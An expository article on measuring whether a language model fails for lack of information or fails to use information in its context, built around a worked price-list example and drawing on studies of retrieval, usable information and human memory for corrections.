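# Testing whether a language model lacks information or fails to use it

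## Two comparisons and a worked example

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use such models to answer questions about documents, work out orders and bookings, and, in the form of *agents*, carry out tasks over many steps. When a model gives a wrong answer, it may have lacked a fact it needed, or it may have had the fact in its input and failed to use it. The wrong answer often looks the same either way, so testers distinguish the two cases by asking the model the same questions with the material arranged differently and comparing the results.

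The *prompt* is the text that a tester or user submits to the model. The *context* is everything the model has as input when it answers: the prompt, any earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents or search results that other software has added. In a test with a single question, the two are the same. What a model learned in training is stored in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and not in the context. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) treats recalling information from the input and drawing on knowledge in the weights as different capabilities.

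A *condition* is one version of a test, with a set of questions and a particular arrangement of the context. The *success rate* in a condition is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Differences between success rates are in percentage points, so a rise from 5% to 55% is 50 points.

A *correction* is a statement that replaces something false or outdated that the model would otherwise rely on. Its *presentation* is everything about it except its content, such as its wording, place in the context, stated source, format and distance from the question. Testers can make two comparisons. The *access contrast* is the difference in behaviour between a condition that contains the correction and one that withholds it. The *use contrast* is the difference in behaviour between two conditions that present the same correction differently.

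### A price list with an outdated price

Suppose a firm has a language model compute the totals of its orders. The prompt includes a price list, which gives the price of the firm's only product as 12 per unit. The price went up in March, but nobody updated the list. The correction is the sentence "The price has been 14 per unit since March." A tester asks the model for the total of each of 200 orders, under four conditions.

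| Condition | Where the price of 14 appears | Right totals (of 200) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction withheld | Nowhere | 10 | 5% |
| Correction at the top | In a sentence at the start of the prompt | 110 | 55% |
| Correction before the question | In the same sentence, just before the question | 170 | 85% |
| Clean | In the price list itself, with no correction | 192 | 96% |

The first row is the *withheld condition*, in which the model does not receive the correction. It still gets ten totals right because those orders are so small that the firm's minimum charge of 50 applies. For example, three units cost 36 at the old price and 42 at the new one, so the customer pays 50 either way. The last row is the *clean condition*, in which the material is already right and needs no correction. The model still gets eight totals wrong through slips in arithmetic or in reading the order,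 which no correction could have prevented.

With the correction at the top, the access contrast is 55 − 5 = 50 points. The model got 100 more orders right than it did without the sentence, so the task needed the fact and the model made some use of it. With the correction just before the question, the access contrast is 85 − 5 = 80 points. The model, the fact and the orders are the same in both calculations, so each figure measures what the model gained from the information in one presentation, not the value of the information itself.

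Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Differences Matter?* that better accuracy with a table of supplied values does not establish that each answer was based on those values. They altered the values in the table and checked whether the answers moved to the new targets. The answers from Jev, a commercial decision service, usually did. In the price-list case, the tester would change 14 to 15 in the correction and check whether the totals changed accordingly.

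The use contrast is 85 − 55 = 30 points, or 60 orders. This is a net figure, and a paired analysis would show how many orders changed in each direction. Both prompts contain the same sentence, so lack of information cannot explain why the model did worse with the sentence at the top.

Real models show effects of this sort. *Physics of Language Models* tested how well models with linear architectures, which carry earlier text forward in compressed form, recall facts stated earlier in the input. With no background text, recall was almost perfect. With 500 unrelated tokens (words or pieces of words) between the fact and the question, it fell to between 72% and 98%, and with 2,000 it reached at most 73%. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, stayed at 99.5% or above with 500 tokens in between. Wording also affects answers. Lai and colleagues found that Jev changed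 its answers more often between equivalent wordings than between repeated runs of an identical text, so chance variation does not account for the whole difference.

The third calculation, the *use shortfall*, is the success rate in the clean condition minus the success rate with the correction present. It is 96 − 55 = 41 points with the correction at the top and 96 − 85 = 11 points with the correction before the question. The model therefore gets 82 fewer totals right in the first case and 22 fewer in the second when it has to apply a correction to the list instead of just reading the list. The use contrast does not capture those last 22 because it compares one imperfect presentation with another. A model that ignored the correction wherever it appeared would have a use contrast of zero and a use shortfall of 91 points.

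Finally, the tester leaves the correction at the top and asks for the current price in a separate run for each order. This direct question is a *recitation check*, which tests whether the model can state the correction it was given. The model answers 14 in 196 of 200 cases (98%), although it had computed only 110 totals correctly from the same material. Most of the wrong totals therefore do not come from an inability to find and read the correction. The check does not show that the model consulted the correction while computing the totals, because the direct question itself draws attention to the price.

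### What a perfect reasoner would do

Suppose the model were replaced by a perfect reasoner who reads the whole prompt, makes no arithmetic errors and applies every correction in it. Without the correction, the perfect reasoner sees only the listed price of 12, multiplies by it, and gets the ten small orders right and the other 190 wrong. A careless reasoner who ignores all corrections gets the same result. Failure when the correction is withheld therefore doesn't show whether a reasoner uses information well. When the prompt includes the correction, the perfect reasoner gets all 200 totals right, while the careless one still gets only ten.

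Vision scientists have long used a formal version of this figure, called the ideal observer. *Evidence for a Global Sampling Process in Extraction of Summary Statistics*, a study of how people judge the sizes of objects in a set, describes it as a theoretical device that performs a task optimally with the available information. The eye loses some of the information in the light that reaches it, and no later processing can recover it. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* explains that ideal observer analysis separates the effects of this loss from inefficiencies in the process that leads to the decision. Researchers work out how well the ideal observer would do and then compare human performance with it, as *The Bayesian boom* outlines.

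The same accounting works for the price list. In the withheld condition, the ideal success rate is 5%, so the model's 95% error rate is due entirely to missing information in the prompt. With the correction at the top, the ideal rate is 100%, so the model's 45% error rate comes from failing to use the correction, apart from a few percentage points of ordinary mistakes.

Unlike an invented price, the answer to a real question may be available to a model from somewhere other than the context. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the accompanying text held enough information for a definite answer. When it did not, the leading models of the time still answered correctly in 35–62% of cases, including some questions that the same models got wrong with no text. A withheld condition built on public facts can therefore have a high success rate, which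 leaves little room for improvement even if a model uses the correction perfectly. Joren and colleagues also argue that a model should abstain or ask for more information when it has too little. That standard would not separate the two reasoners here, because nothing in the prompt suggests that a price of 12 is out of date.

### Different faults, different repairs

If a model lacks information, the obvious remedy is to supply it. This doesn't help when the model already has the information but uses it poorly. In the price-list case, the firm could add the correct price to its prompt and still get 90 of 200 totals wrong. Moving the sentence that contains the correct price would fix 60 of those errors, and correcting the list itself would fix 82.

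The question often comes up in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches a store of documents and pastes what it finds into the model's context. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) asked GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about long conversations, which were stored in a searchable memory. A second language model judged what had gone wrong in each incorrect answer. Depending on the set-up, 11–46% of all questions were retrieval failures, in which the search had not brought up enough information. Only 4–8% were utilisation failures, in which the model had at least one relevant entry and still answered wrongly. Better search was therefore the right fix. With the conversations stored as raw text, replacing keyword search with a combined method raised accuracy from 59.2% to 81.1%, while the rate of utilisation failures barely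 changed.

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, found the reverse in much smaller models. He gave each model a passage containing the answer, so search quality could not affect the results. On questions it had failed without a passage, a seven-billion-parameter model gave the exact answer 14.6% of the time, or about 21% under more lenient scoring. On questions it had answered correctly without a passage, adding one lowered its accuracy from 100% to 58.4%.

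A weakness of this design is that Pandey chose the passages by searching for the answer string, which can appear in a text that does not answer the question. Joren and colleagues checked this shortcut against 115 hand-labelled cases and found that about 13% of the texts containing the answer string did not have enough information to answer the question. Some of Pandey's failures may therefore be due to missing information, but an error of that size is far too small to explain a failure rate of 85%. The two studies used different models, questions and scoring, so they do not contradict each other, but they show that a tester cannot assume either diagnosis in advance.

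Large models can also use information poorly. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the closest published parallel to the price list, studies contexts in which later statements replace earlier ones. In one experiment, the context was a warehouse or software-release log of 2,048 operations, and each question was about the current state of one item. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when the researchers replaced the log with a snapshot of the final state, which serves as a clean condition. The use shortfalls are therefore 77.5 and 55 percentage points. Opus's shortfall is partly due to response length, since nine of its responses reached the output limit before they were complete. Following 2,048 operations is also far more work than applying one sentence about a price, so both shortfalls combine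 failures to use updates with the difficulty of tracking so many of them.

### Other names for the same distinction

Neither contrast has a settled name. The oldest pair of terms comes from the psychology of memory, where *availability* means that a memory is stored and *accessibility* means that the person can recall it under the current conditions. Researchers who study facts in a model's weights have adopted similar terms. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use *encoding* and *recall*, and they stress that accuracy alone cannot distinguish encoding failures from recall failures, even though more training data may fix the first and not the second. In their test, a model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one of two tasks that quote the original text leading up to it, and knows the fact only if it correctly answers all four differently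 phrased questions about it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls knowledge *accessible* if at least one rewording of a question elicits the right answer. A fact that a model produces under only one of four phrasings is accessible by that definition but not known by Calderon and colleagues' standard, so results stated in these terms do not carry over from one study to another.

For information in the context, the most common pair of terms is *retrieval* and *utilisation*, used for example by Yuan and colleagues and by Pandey. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) classifies agent failures using the terms *insufficient context* and *context miss*. Its *context miss* category is broader than poor use, because it includes any firm conclusion for which the agent cites no support. All these terms are labels applied to single failures after they occur. A contrast is a difference between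 success rates under conditions the tester has set, and it does not identify the cause of any one answer.

Other authors also distinguish between having a piece of information and acting on it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) separates *cue identification* (recognising a feature of the evidence) from *cue influence* (letting that feature affect the decision). Lai and colleagues distinguish between information that is *recoverable* and information that the model used. Guo and colleagues contrast *retaining* an update with using it. They call the error of answering with an old value *stale binding*, and the model makes this error when it multiplies by 12.

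da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, made both comparisons in one study, under names of their own. Their *context gain* is an access contrast: the score with a passage minus the score without it, where the score measures the overlap in words with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Their *comprehension gap* is a use contrast in which the presentation that varies is the language of the passage, while question and answer stay in English. Averaged over 16 languages, the gap to English was 0.078, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.072 to 0.084. The context gain was 0.147 for passages in English and 0.006 for the same passages in Fon, a West African language, so the models answered hardly better with a Fon text than with no text at all. That second comparison rests on only 36 questions and four models, and its two conditions also differed in their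 instructions and settings, so the figures for context gain are much less certain than the gap.

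## What follows from each comparison

Write R(p) for the success rate when the tester gives the correction in presentation p, R(0) for the rate when the tester withholds it, and R(c) for the rate in the clean condition. The three quantities from the price-list example are then:

- Access contrast: A(p) = R(p) − R(0)
- Use contrast: U(p, q) = R(p) − R(q)
- Use shortfall: S(p) = R(c) − R(p)

Subtracting one access contrast from another cancels R(0) and leaves a use contrast:

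A(p) − A(q) = [R(p) − R(0)] − [R(q) − R(0)] = R(p) − R(q) = U(p, q)

In the price-list example, 80 − 50 gives the same 30 points as 85 − 55 because R(0) cancels. This works only if both access contrasts use the same withheld condition. If one study uses invented prices and another uses public facts that its models partly know, their values of R(0) differ, and the difference between their access contrasts mixes the effects of presentation and prior knowledge.

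The access contrast and the use shortfall add up to R(c) − R(0), which does not depend on the presentation. In the example this sum is 91 points, of which the model gains 50 in one presentation and 80 in the other. The shortfall can therefore be large even when the access contrast is positive, and the tester needs the clean rate to calculate it. A rise from 5% to 55% leaves a shortfall of 1 point if the clean rate is 56%, and 41 points if it is 96%.

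### Reading differences together with levels

| Result | What follows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Access contrast above zero | The added text helped in this presentation | How often the model fails with the correction present |
| Access contrast of zero | The added text brought no net gain | Whether the model knew the fact, disregarded it or did not need it |
| Use contrast other than zero | Presentation affects success | Which feature of the presentation matters |
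| Use contrast of zero | Neither presentation works better on balance | Whether the model applies the correction in both or in neither |
| Success in one presentation | The model can apply the correction in that presentation | Whether it can do so in others |
| Failure in every presentation tried | None of these presentations is enough | Whether an untried one would be |

An access contrast of zero has several possible causes, which the accuracy in each condition helps narrow down. If the model gets 96% of the totals right with and without the correction, it may have learned the price in training, or the orders may all be small enough that the minimum charge applies. Inventing a price of 15 can separate these cases. A model that relied on its training will then fail when the correction is withheld, but an order for three units will still cost the minimum of 50. If the model gets 5% right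 in both conditions, it either did not use the correction or failed to apply it correctly.

The access contrast can also be zero because gains and losses cancel. Pandey's seven-billion-parameter model gained 14.6 points on questions it had failed without a passage and lost 41.6 points on the others. If it had failed 74% of the questions in a set without a passage, these changes would cancel almost exactly, even though the passages had changed more than a fifth of the results.

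The use contrast has the same weakness, because it is zero for both a perfect reasoner and a careless one. If a report gives only the difference, readers can't tell whether both rates are 96%, which requires no repair, or both are 5%, which requires a different model or a corrected list.

Success in a single presentation is strong evidence that the model can use the information, provided that the success rate clearly exceeds the withheld rate. The 85% success rate with the correction just before the question shows that the model can multiply by 14 and can follow the correction instead of the list. Weak arithmetic therefore cannot explain most of its errors when the correction is at the top. Each failed presentation makes it more likely that the model cannot use the information, but does not prove it, because the model might still succeed if the correction were reworded, repeated, or put in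 a table.

### Does a gain show that the model used the fact?

A critic might call the use contrast unnecessary. If a model fails without a fact and succeeds with it, the model has evidently used the fact, so the access contrast alone shows that it can.

This is largely right for the price list. The model needs the number 14 to reach the correct total of a large order, and an irrelevant sentence would not supply it. When the answer depends on a value that the model could not have guessed, and the tester has changed nothing else, a gain in correct answers shows that the value influenced at least that many answers. This conclusion covers 100 orders in one presentation, but not the 90 orders that the model still got wrong or another prompt, where the sentence may appear in a different place.

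The inference is weaker when there are only a few possible answers. Suppose a model is asked whether the listed price is still valid, and it answers yes by default. Adding the correction may change the answer to no, but so may adding a remark that the firm reviews its prices every spring, because the topic alone raises doubt. An added sentence can also imply an instruction to look for changes, and extra text of any kind may alter the answer.

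Models often change their answers when a question is only reworded. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%. More rewording also led to more changes. A small Llama model changed its advice on whether a patient could manage at home in 6% of cases when 5% of the tokens were reworded, and in 14% when 60% were.

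These figures count changes in either direction, which partly cancel in a success rate, but they cancel very little when nearly all the original answers were wrong. Suppose a model gets 5% of a set of yes-or-no questions right without the correction, and an irrelevant sentence reverses 14% of its answers regardless of whether they were right. The sentence then makes 13.3% of all answers right and 0.7% wrong, a gain of 12.6 points without any relevant information. If the answers are order totals, a changed answer is almost always another wrong number, so the same rate of change produces hardly any gain.

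An instruction can have a similar effect. Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, gave a model a story about a fish and the question "Were they excited?", which the story does not answer. Given the same story and question, the model correctly said no when asked whether the question was answerable, but gave a wrong response when told to answer or say that it did not know. This is a single example, and a yes-or-no format makes a lucky guess more likely, but the example shows why a correction that implies an instruction may help for reasons other than its content.

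Testers can estimate the effect of length with *matched filler*, irrelevant text of the same length and form that they put where the correction would stand. If R(f) is the success rate with filler, the access contrast splits into two parts:

R(p) − R(0) = [R(p) − R(f)] + [R(f) − R(0)]

The second bracket is the effect that any added text of that form would have had. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses such a control in a scenario about a trade based on a non-public source. The experiment varies how much a manager named Amy already knows about the trade's origin, and the control prompts include one extra clause, matched in form, about quarterly figures. If answers shift when that clause is added, the added language caused the shift, not Amy's knowledge.

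Changing the value in the correction controls for a topic cue or an implied instruction, which filler about another subject does not. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) describes a similar choice in economics, where a passive control group receives no information, while an active design compares people who receive different signals. The access contrast is a passive design, whereas replacing 14 with 15 in the correction, in the way that Lai and colleagues altered their table, is an active one. Both versions of the correction have the same length, topic and implied instruction, so if the totals move to the new target, the change in value must be the cause.

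A fact can affect an answer indirectly. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) point out in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that people who learn one attribute of a hypothetical case update their beliefs about its other attributes. For example, calling a country a democracy changes where they think it is. A model that reads about a price rise might conclude that the delivery fee on the same list is out of date. The access contrast measures the effect of the whole added sentence, including such inferences.

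### One correction, several versions

Medical researchers face a related problem when a treatment comes in more than one form. In *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, VanderWeele and Hernan (2011) use the example of surgery that any of three surgeons might perform. They write Y(a, k) for the outcome a patient would have under treatment a in version k, so Y(1, 2) is the outcome after surgery by surgeon 2. The simpler Y(a) makes sense only if the version does not affect the outcome, an assumption VanderWeele named *treatment variation irrelevance*.

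A correction is a treatment in this sense, and its presentations are the versions. The access contrast compares the average outcome with the correction in version k to the average outcome without it. The use contrast compares the average outcomes under two versions, E[Y(1, k)] and E[Y(1, k′)], with the correction present in both. VanderWeele and Hernan mention this comparison as a special case of their general formula. If the use contrast is not zero, the versions are not interchangeable, so a phrase such as "the effect of the correction" has no definite meaning until the speaker names a version or a mixture of versions.

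VanderWeele and Hernan also define an overall effect, which averages over the versions that people would receive. For the price list, suppose the firm's software puts the correction at the top of 80% of prompts and just before the question in the rest. The overall access contrast is then 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56 points. If the software used each position equally often, the contrast would be 65 points, even though the model and the fact are the same.

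Whether the average or the separate figures are more useful depends on who controls the version. A patient who cannot choose the surgeon needs the average, and so does a firm whose search software determines where retrieved sentences appear. A firm that writes its own prompts can choose the better position, so it needs the separate figures. VanderWeele and Hernan note that versions may be equivalent for one outcome but not for another, so position could make no difference to a recitation check and still change the order totals by 30 points.

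Versions can differ in more than wording and place. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) mentions doses and starting times as versions of a treatment. For a language model, the nearest equivalents are how many times the prompt repeats the correction and when in a conversation it appears. The withheld condition also has versions, since a tester can leave the space empty or fill it with irrelevant text, and R(0) may differ between them.

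Yang and colleagues apply this reasoning to prompts. An experimenter can change a variable such as the patient's gender only by changing words, so every edit also makes incidental changes to the text. They list three remedies from causal inference: narrow the intervention until differences between versions of the edit no longer matter, vary the wording and show that the effect is stable, or estimate an average over versions. They chose the third and compared targeted edits with paraphrases that changed a similar share of the tokens. When they re-examined an earlier study of medical advice this way, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect, and none of those concerned gender.

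Yang and colleagues checked that their method could detect a strong effect by swapping the patient's gender and asking whether the patient was male. The two Llama models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, far more than after a paraphrase. A correction that supplies a necessary number should also change far more answers than a paraphrase does. A null result is harder to interpret because, as they caution, a paraphrase may alter the meaning and so change some answers itself. A targeted edit that changes no more answers than a paraphrase may therefore still have had an effect.

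### Usable information

Information theory offers a way to describe how two texts can contain the same information and yet be of unequal help to a reader. In the theory that Claude Shannon founded, the *entropy* H(Y) measures the uncertainty about an unknown Y in bits; the result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The *mutual information* between a text X and the unknown Y is the amount by which the text reduces that uncertainty:

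I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

This formula assumes a reader with unlimited powers of computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace that reader with a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use:

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y|∅) − Hᵥ(Y|X)

Hᵥ(Y|X) is the lowest average value of −log f[x](y) that any predictor f in V can achieve, where f[x](y) is the probability f assigns to the true answer y given the text x. Hᵥ(Y|∅) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no text. If V contains every possible predictor, the second formula equals the first.

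An example shows how the two measures can differ. Suppose the price is equally likely to be 12 or 14. A note contains one of these numbers and the letter K or S, which the writer picks by tossing a coin. In a plain note, the number is the price and the letter means nothing. In a coded note, K means the number is the price, and S means the price is the other number. Swapping the number whenever the letter is S turns a plain note into a coded one and back, so the rewording is reversible and both notes have one bit of mutual information with the price.

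Now let V consist of predictors that use only the number. With a plain note, the best one predicts the price correctly and with certainty, so Hᵥ(Y|X) is zero and the note supplies one bit of usable information. With a coded note, the number matches the price half the time, so the best predictor gives each price a probability of one half. Hᵥ(Y|X) stays at one bit, and the usable information is zero. If V also includes predictors that use the letter, both notes supply one bit.

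Xu and colleagues make the same point with encryption. Encrypted and plain text have the same mutual information with whatever one wants to predict, but a reader without enormous computing power can use only the plain text. Decryption therefore increases usable information, even though no processing can increase mutual information. Similarly, a firm that moves a correction closer to the question adds no Shannon information but may give the model more usable information.

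The use contrast resembles a difference in usable information between two presentations, in which the term Hᵥ(Y|∅) cancels just as R(0) does. However, usable information depends on the best predictor in a set, while a test measures one particular model as it stands. Usable information can never fall below zero, because Xu and colleagues require that every predictor's forecasts also be available to a reader who ignores the text. An actual model does not always ignore a distracting text, so its access contrast can be negative, as Pandey's was on questions the model had already answered. A variant of usable information for single cases can also be negative. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) explain in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that a negative value means the model would do better to ignore the input.

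Frey and Ethayarajh applied the measure of usable information to changes in presentation. They trained Llama models on product listings from the online marketplace Etsy to predict whether GPT-5-mini would select an item, and compared listings from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The information that the models could use rose by 0.143 bits, while a study with human readers found little or no change in what people could use. The measure can therefore distinguish between model and human readers, but this comparison is not a use contrast, because the later listings describe different products and may contain different facts.

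### Information retained and information lost

If the model fails in every presentation tried, either it no longer has the information in any form, or it has the information and does not apply it. Wu (2026) separates these cases with two short proofs in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, a philosophical paper on learning from experience.

Wu illustrates failed access with two systems that learn a hidden bit, 0 or 1, from one example. Both store the bit in a register and report it correctly on request, so both would pass every recitation check. Their task is then to return an input digit unchanged if the hidden bit is 0 and to reverse it if the bit is 1. One system consults the register and is always right. The other always returns the digit unchanged, so it is wrong whenever the hidden bit is 1, which is half the time. Wu calculates that both registers still supply one bit of usable information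 to a suitable set of predictors. Usable information therefore does not show whether a system uses what it has stored.

Information is lost when two different histories leave a system in exactly the same state. If a question has a different right answer for each history, no procedure can answer it correctly in both cases, and even a randomised one errs at least half the time when the two histories are equally likely. Any reader faces this problem in the withheld condition, because without the correction the prompt for a firm that charges 14 is identical to the prompt for a firm that charges 15. Adding the correction makes the prompts differ, but the model's internal state may still lose the difference if the architecture compresses earlier text, as the linear architectures in *Physics of Language Models* do.

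Wrong answers alone cannot establish that a model has lost the relevant distinction. Wu makes this point about models that learn a fact from name to description and then fail when asked for the name given the description. Wu therefore proposes comparing the result with a condition that supplies the fact, checking whether the distinction can still be recovered, and intervening on the state that seems responsible.

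A new prompt that brings out the right answer is evidence that the model had the information but failed to access it. Wu traces this distinction between having information and accessing it to the psychologists Tulving and Pearlstone. But the new prompt may also add information. If the tester moves the price correction next to the question and also writes "remember that the list is old", the second prompt contains a hint that the first one lacked. The comparison is no longer a pure use contrast, and the hint may explain the improvement.

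### When wording and source are evidence

Another objection to the use contrast is that a change in behaviour between two presentations of a fact may not be a fault, because the way someone states the fact can be evidence about the world.

Psychologists have made this argument about human judgement. People rate ground beef more favourably when the label says "75% lean" than when it says "25% fat", and many researchers have treated this as a bias because the two labels are logically equivalent. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative explanation, in which people sensibly infer from the first label that ground beef is usually less lean than this, and from the second that it is usually less fatty, and rate the beef accordingly. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two wordings *information equivalent* only if listeners can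 infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. They argue that responding differently to two wordings does not show irrationality unless the wordings meet that condition.

The objection is strongest when the tester varies the source. If the new price comes from the purchasing manager in one prompt and an anonymous commenter in the other, a reasonable reader will trust the manager more, so a use contrast between these prompts partly measures good judgement. Position can also be evidence. In the price-list example, when the correction appears above the undated list, a reader might suspect that the list is newer. The tester can remove that reason for doubt by dating the list to February.

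To allow for legitimate differences, the tester can work out how a perfect reasoner would respond to each presentation. If R*(p) and R*(q) are that reasoner's success rates, the part of the use contrast that the evidence does not justify is

[R(p) − R(q)] − [R*(p) − R*(q)]

Some changes carry no evidence, such as adding 2,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the correction and the question. For these, the second bracket is zero and the whole contrast counts as a fault. If the change is to the correction's source, the second bracket may be large, and its size depends on how much the tester thinks a reasonable reader should trust an anonymous comment. Testers can avoid that judgement by stating in both prompts that the correction is authoritative, or by varying only features that are irrelevant to whether it is true.

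The objection that sources are evidence justifies a difference only if the model follows the manager's notice more often than the anonymous comment. If it follows the comment more often, the objection makes its behaviour harder to defend. Either way, a firm that needs correct totals has to deal with the difference, for instance by naming a trustworthy source.

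## Experiments with people

Psychologists and economists faced the same ambiguity decades before anyone tested a language model. A pupil who cannot recall a word may have lost it from memory or may just be unable to retrieve it. A reader who repeats a false claim may have missed the correction, or may remember it and still repeat the claim. Researchers developed ways to distinguish such cases in four lines of work.

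### Words in memory that people cannot recall

In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) played recorded word lists to high-school pupils around Toronto and analysed the answers of 929 of them. The lists had 12, 24 or 48 words, in categories of one, two or four words each. The recording gave the name of each category before its words, for example "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". The pupils had to remember the words but not the category names. Immediately afterwards, they wrote down the words they remembered, half of each class on blank numbered lines and the other half on answer sheets that listed the category names.

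Both halves of a class heard the same recording, and nobody knew in advance whether their answer sheet would include the category names, so on average both halves had the same words in memory when the test began. The pupils with category names recalled more words from each of the nine lists, and the difference was significant for eight. From the list of 48 words in 48 categories, they recalled about 35, compared with about 16 for the pupils without names. The second group must therefore have had roughly 20 words in memory that they could not recall without the category names.

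This conclusion depends on treating the groups alike until recall, because an earlier difference could change what people store. It also depends on the cue not giving away the answer. Tulving and Pearlstone considered recognition tests less suitable because people see the word itself and only have to say whether it was on the list.

A category name could still help people guess. To estimate by how much, Tulving and Pearlstone used the 24-word list with four words per category, which had the smallest of the eight significant differences. Pupils given category names wrote down 3.1 more words than the others, counting wrong ones, and got 1.7 more right. Using norms for how often people think of each word when given its category, they estimated that guessing would account for only 0.16 of the 1.7 additional correct words.

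The cues also helped show that pupils without the category names had mostly missed whole categories. Pupils given the names recalled words from more categories, but once they had recalled one word from a category of two or four words, they did no better than the others at recalling the rest. Both groups averaged 2.32 words per recalled category.

All pupils then took a second test with the category names. Those who had taken the first test without them improved on eight of the nine lists, but never did as well as those who had the names both times. Tulving and Pearlstone did not analyse these results further, because the first test might have changed what the pupils had in memory.

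### Readers who remember a correction and ignore it

In *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert studied corrections by giving 64 students a booklet of 13 short reports about a warehouse fire. One report stated that a closet where the fire might have started contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. In a later message, the police said the closet had been empty. Some students read this correction immediately after the claim, and others read it several messages later. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty, so it never saw the false claim.

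The students then answered ten questions that required inferences, such as why the fire had been so intense. Those who read the immediate correction gave an average of 4.0 answers consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas, and those who read the delayed correction gave 3.5. The control group, which had not read the claim, gave 1.3, so the raw counts overstate the claim's influence. The corrected groups gave more such answers than the control group even though 90.9% of the immediate group and all of the delayed group recalled the correction. Excluding the few who did not recall it did not change the pattern of results.

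The experiment also tested whether the correction's position or wording affected readers' use of it. Moving the correction closer to the claim did not reduce reliance on the claim. Half of the corrected readers were told more directly that there had been no paint or cylinders in the closet. They referred to these materials somewhat less often, but the difference was not significant, and they also remembered less of the other reports.

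In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), Johnson and Seifert tested whether a correction works better if it supplies another cause. Some of the 81 students read only that the closet had been empty, while others also read that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags, which suggested arson. The table gives the average number of answers that fitted each explanation.

| Group | Paint and gas reported | Later messages | Answers fitting paint and gas | Answers fitting arson |
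|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Yes | No correction, no rags | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Correction only | Yes | Closet was empty | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Correction and alternative | Yes | Closet was empty, rags found | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Arson control | No | Rags found | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The correction on its own made almost no difference, although 95.2% of that group recalled it. Readers who were also given an alternative cause came close to the arson control, even though only 75.0% of them recalled the correction, so better recall did not go with better use of the correction. These readers still mentioned the paint or gas 3.25 times on average, compared with 0.29 times in the arson control.

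Johnson and Seifert attribute the result to the role the paint and gas play in the story. A reader who discards them has no cause for the explosions and toxic fumes, and so keeps using the discredited cause until another can replace it. A separate experiment with 61 students supports this account. When the paint and gas were in a shop across the street, 80% of readers could recall them when asked, but few used them to explain the fire. Johnson and Seifert report the same pattern across five experiments in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), the journal article that named the phenomenon.

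Some of this influence may be reasonable. The reports also describe thick, oily smoke and explosions, which fit burning paint and gas. A reader who saw two conflicting police messages might suspect that the first was right, whereas a reader in the control group never saw that message. The memory questions tested only whether readers recalled the correction, not whether they believed it. Comparing readers who received only the correction with readers who also learned of the rags does not isolate the use of information either, because the rags are new evidence.

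A close replication found a smaller effect. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, translated the story into French and tested 44 people online. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four explanations by plausibility. Those who had read the false claim and its correction gave 21.7 of 60 points to explanations based on the claim. The control group gave 15.8, close to the 15 expected from an even division. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.29), compared with 1.52 in the original study. The groups scored nearly the same on eight memory questions, but only two of those concerned the information that differed between the groups.

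An earlier attempt by Connor Desai and Reimers in 2019 gave a less clear result. According to Laurent and colleagues, its control group did not read the false claim but did read the correction, which mentioned the paint and gas in order to deny them. Both groups referred to these materials equally often. Either the correction had removed the false claim's influence, or reading about paint and gas in the correction was enough to make the control group mention them. Laurent and colleagues add that the wider literature, including a 2020 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky, generally finds that false claims keep a small influence after correction. They also cite a 2018 meta-analysis in which corrections moderately reduced belief in false claims, so the correction in the table, which had almost no effect, is not typical.

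### Passive and active controls

Economists use information experiments mainly to find out how beliefs affect choices. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart survey this work in *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (2023). They note, for example, that researchers cannot change the state of the economy for an experiment but can change how likely people think a recession is.

A *passive control* group receives no information, whereas an *active control* group receives different information, like a price of 15 instead of 14 in the price-list example. A simple model of learning shows how the two comparisons differ. Suppose a person who expects inflation of b reads a forecast of s and moves a fraction λ of the way towards it:

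new expectation = b + λ(s − b)

With a passive control, the effect on this person is λ(s − b), so it depends on the person's prior belief. Suppose λ is one half and the forecast is 3%. Someone who expected 1% now expects 2%, and someone who expected 5% now expects 4%. If the sample has equal numbers of each, the average effect is zero, even though everyone has learned something. Haaland and colleagues recommend measuring beliefs beforehand, especially in passive designs, so that researchers can estimate effects separately for people with different prior beliefs.

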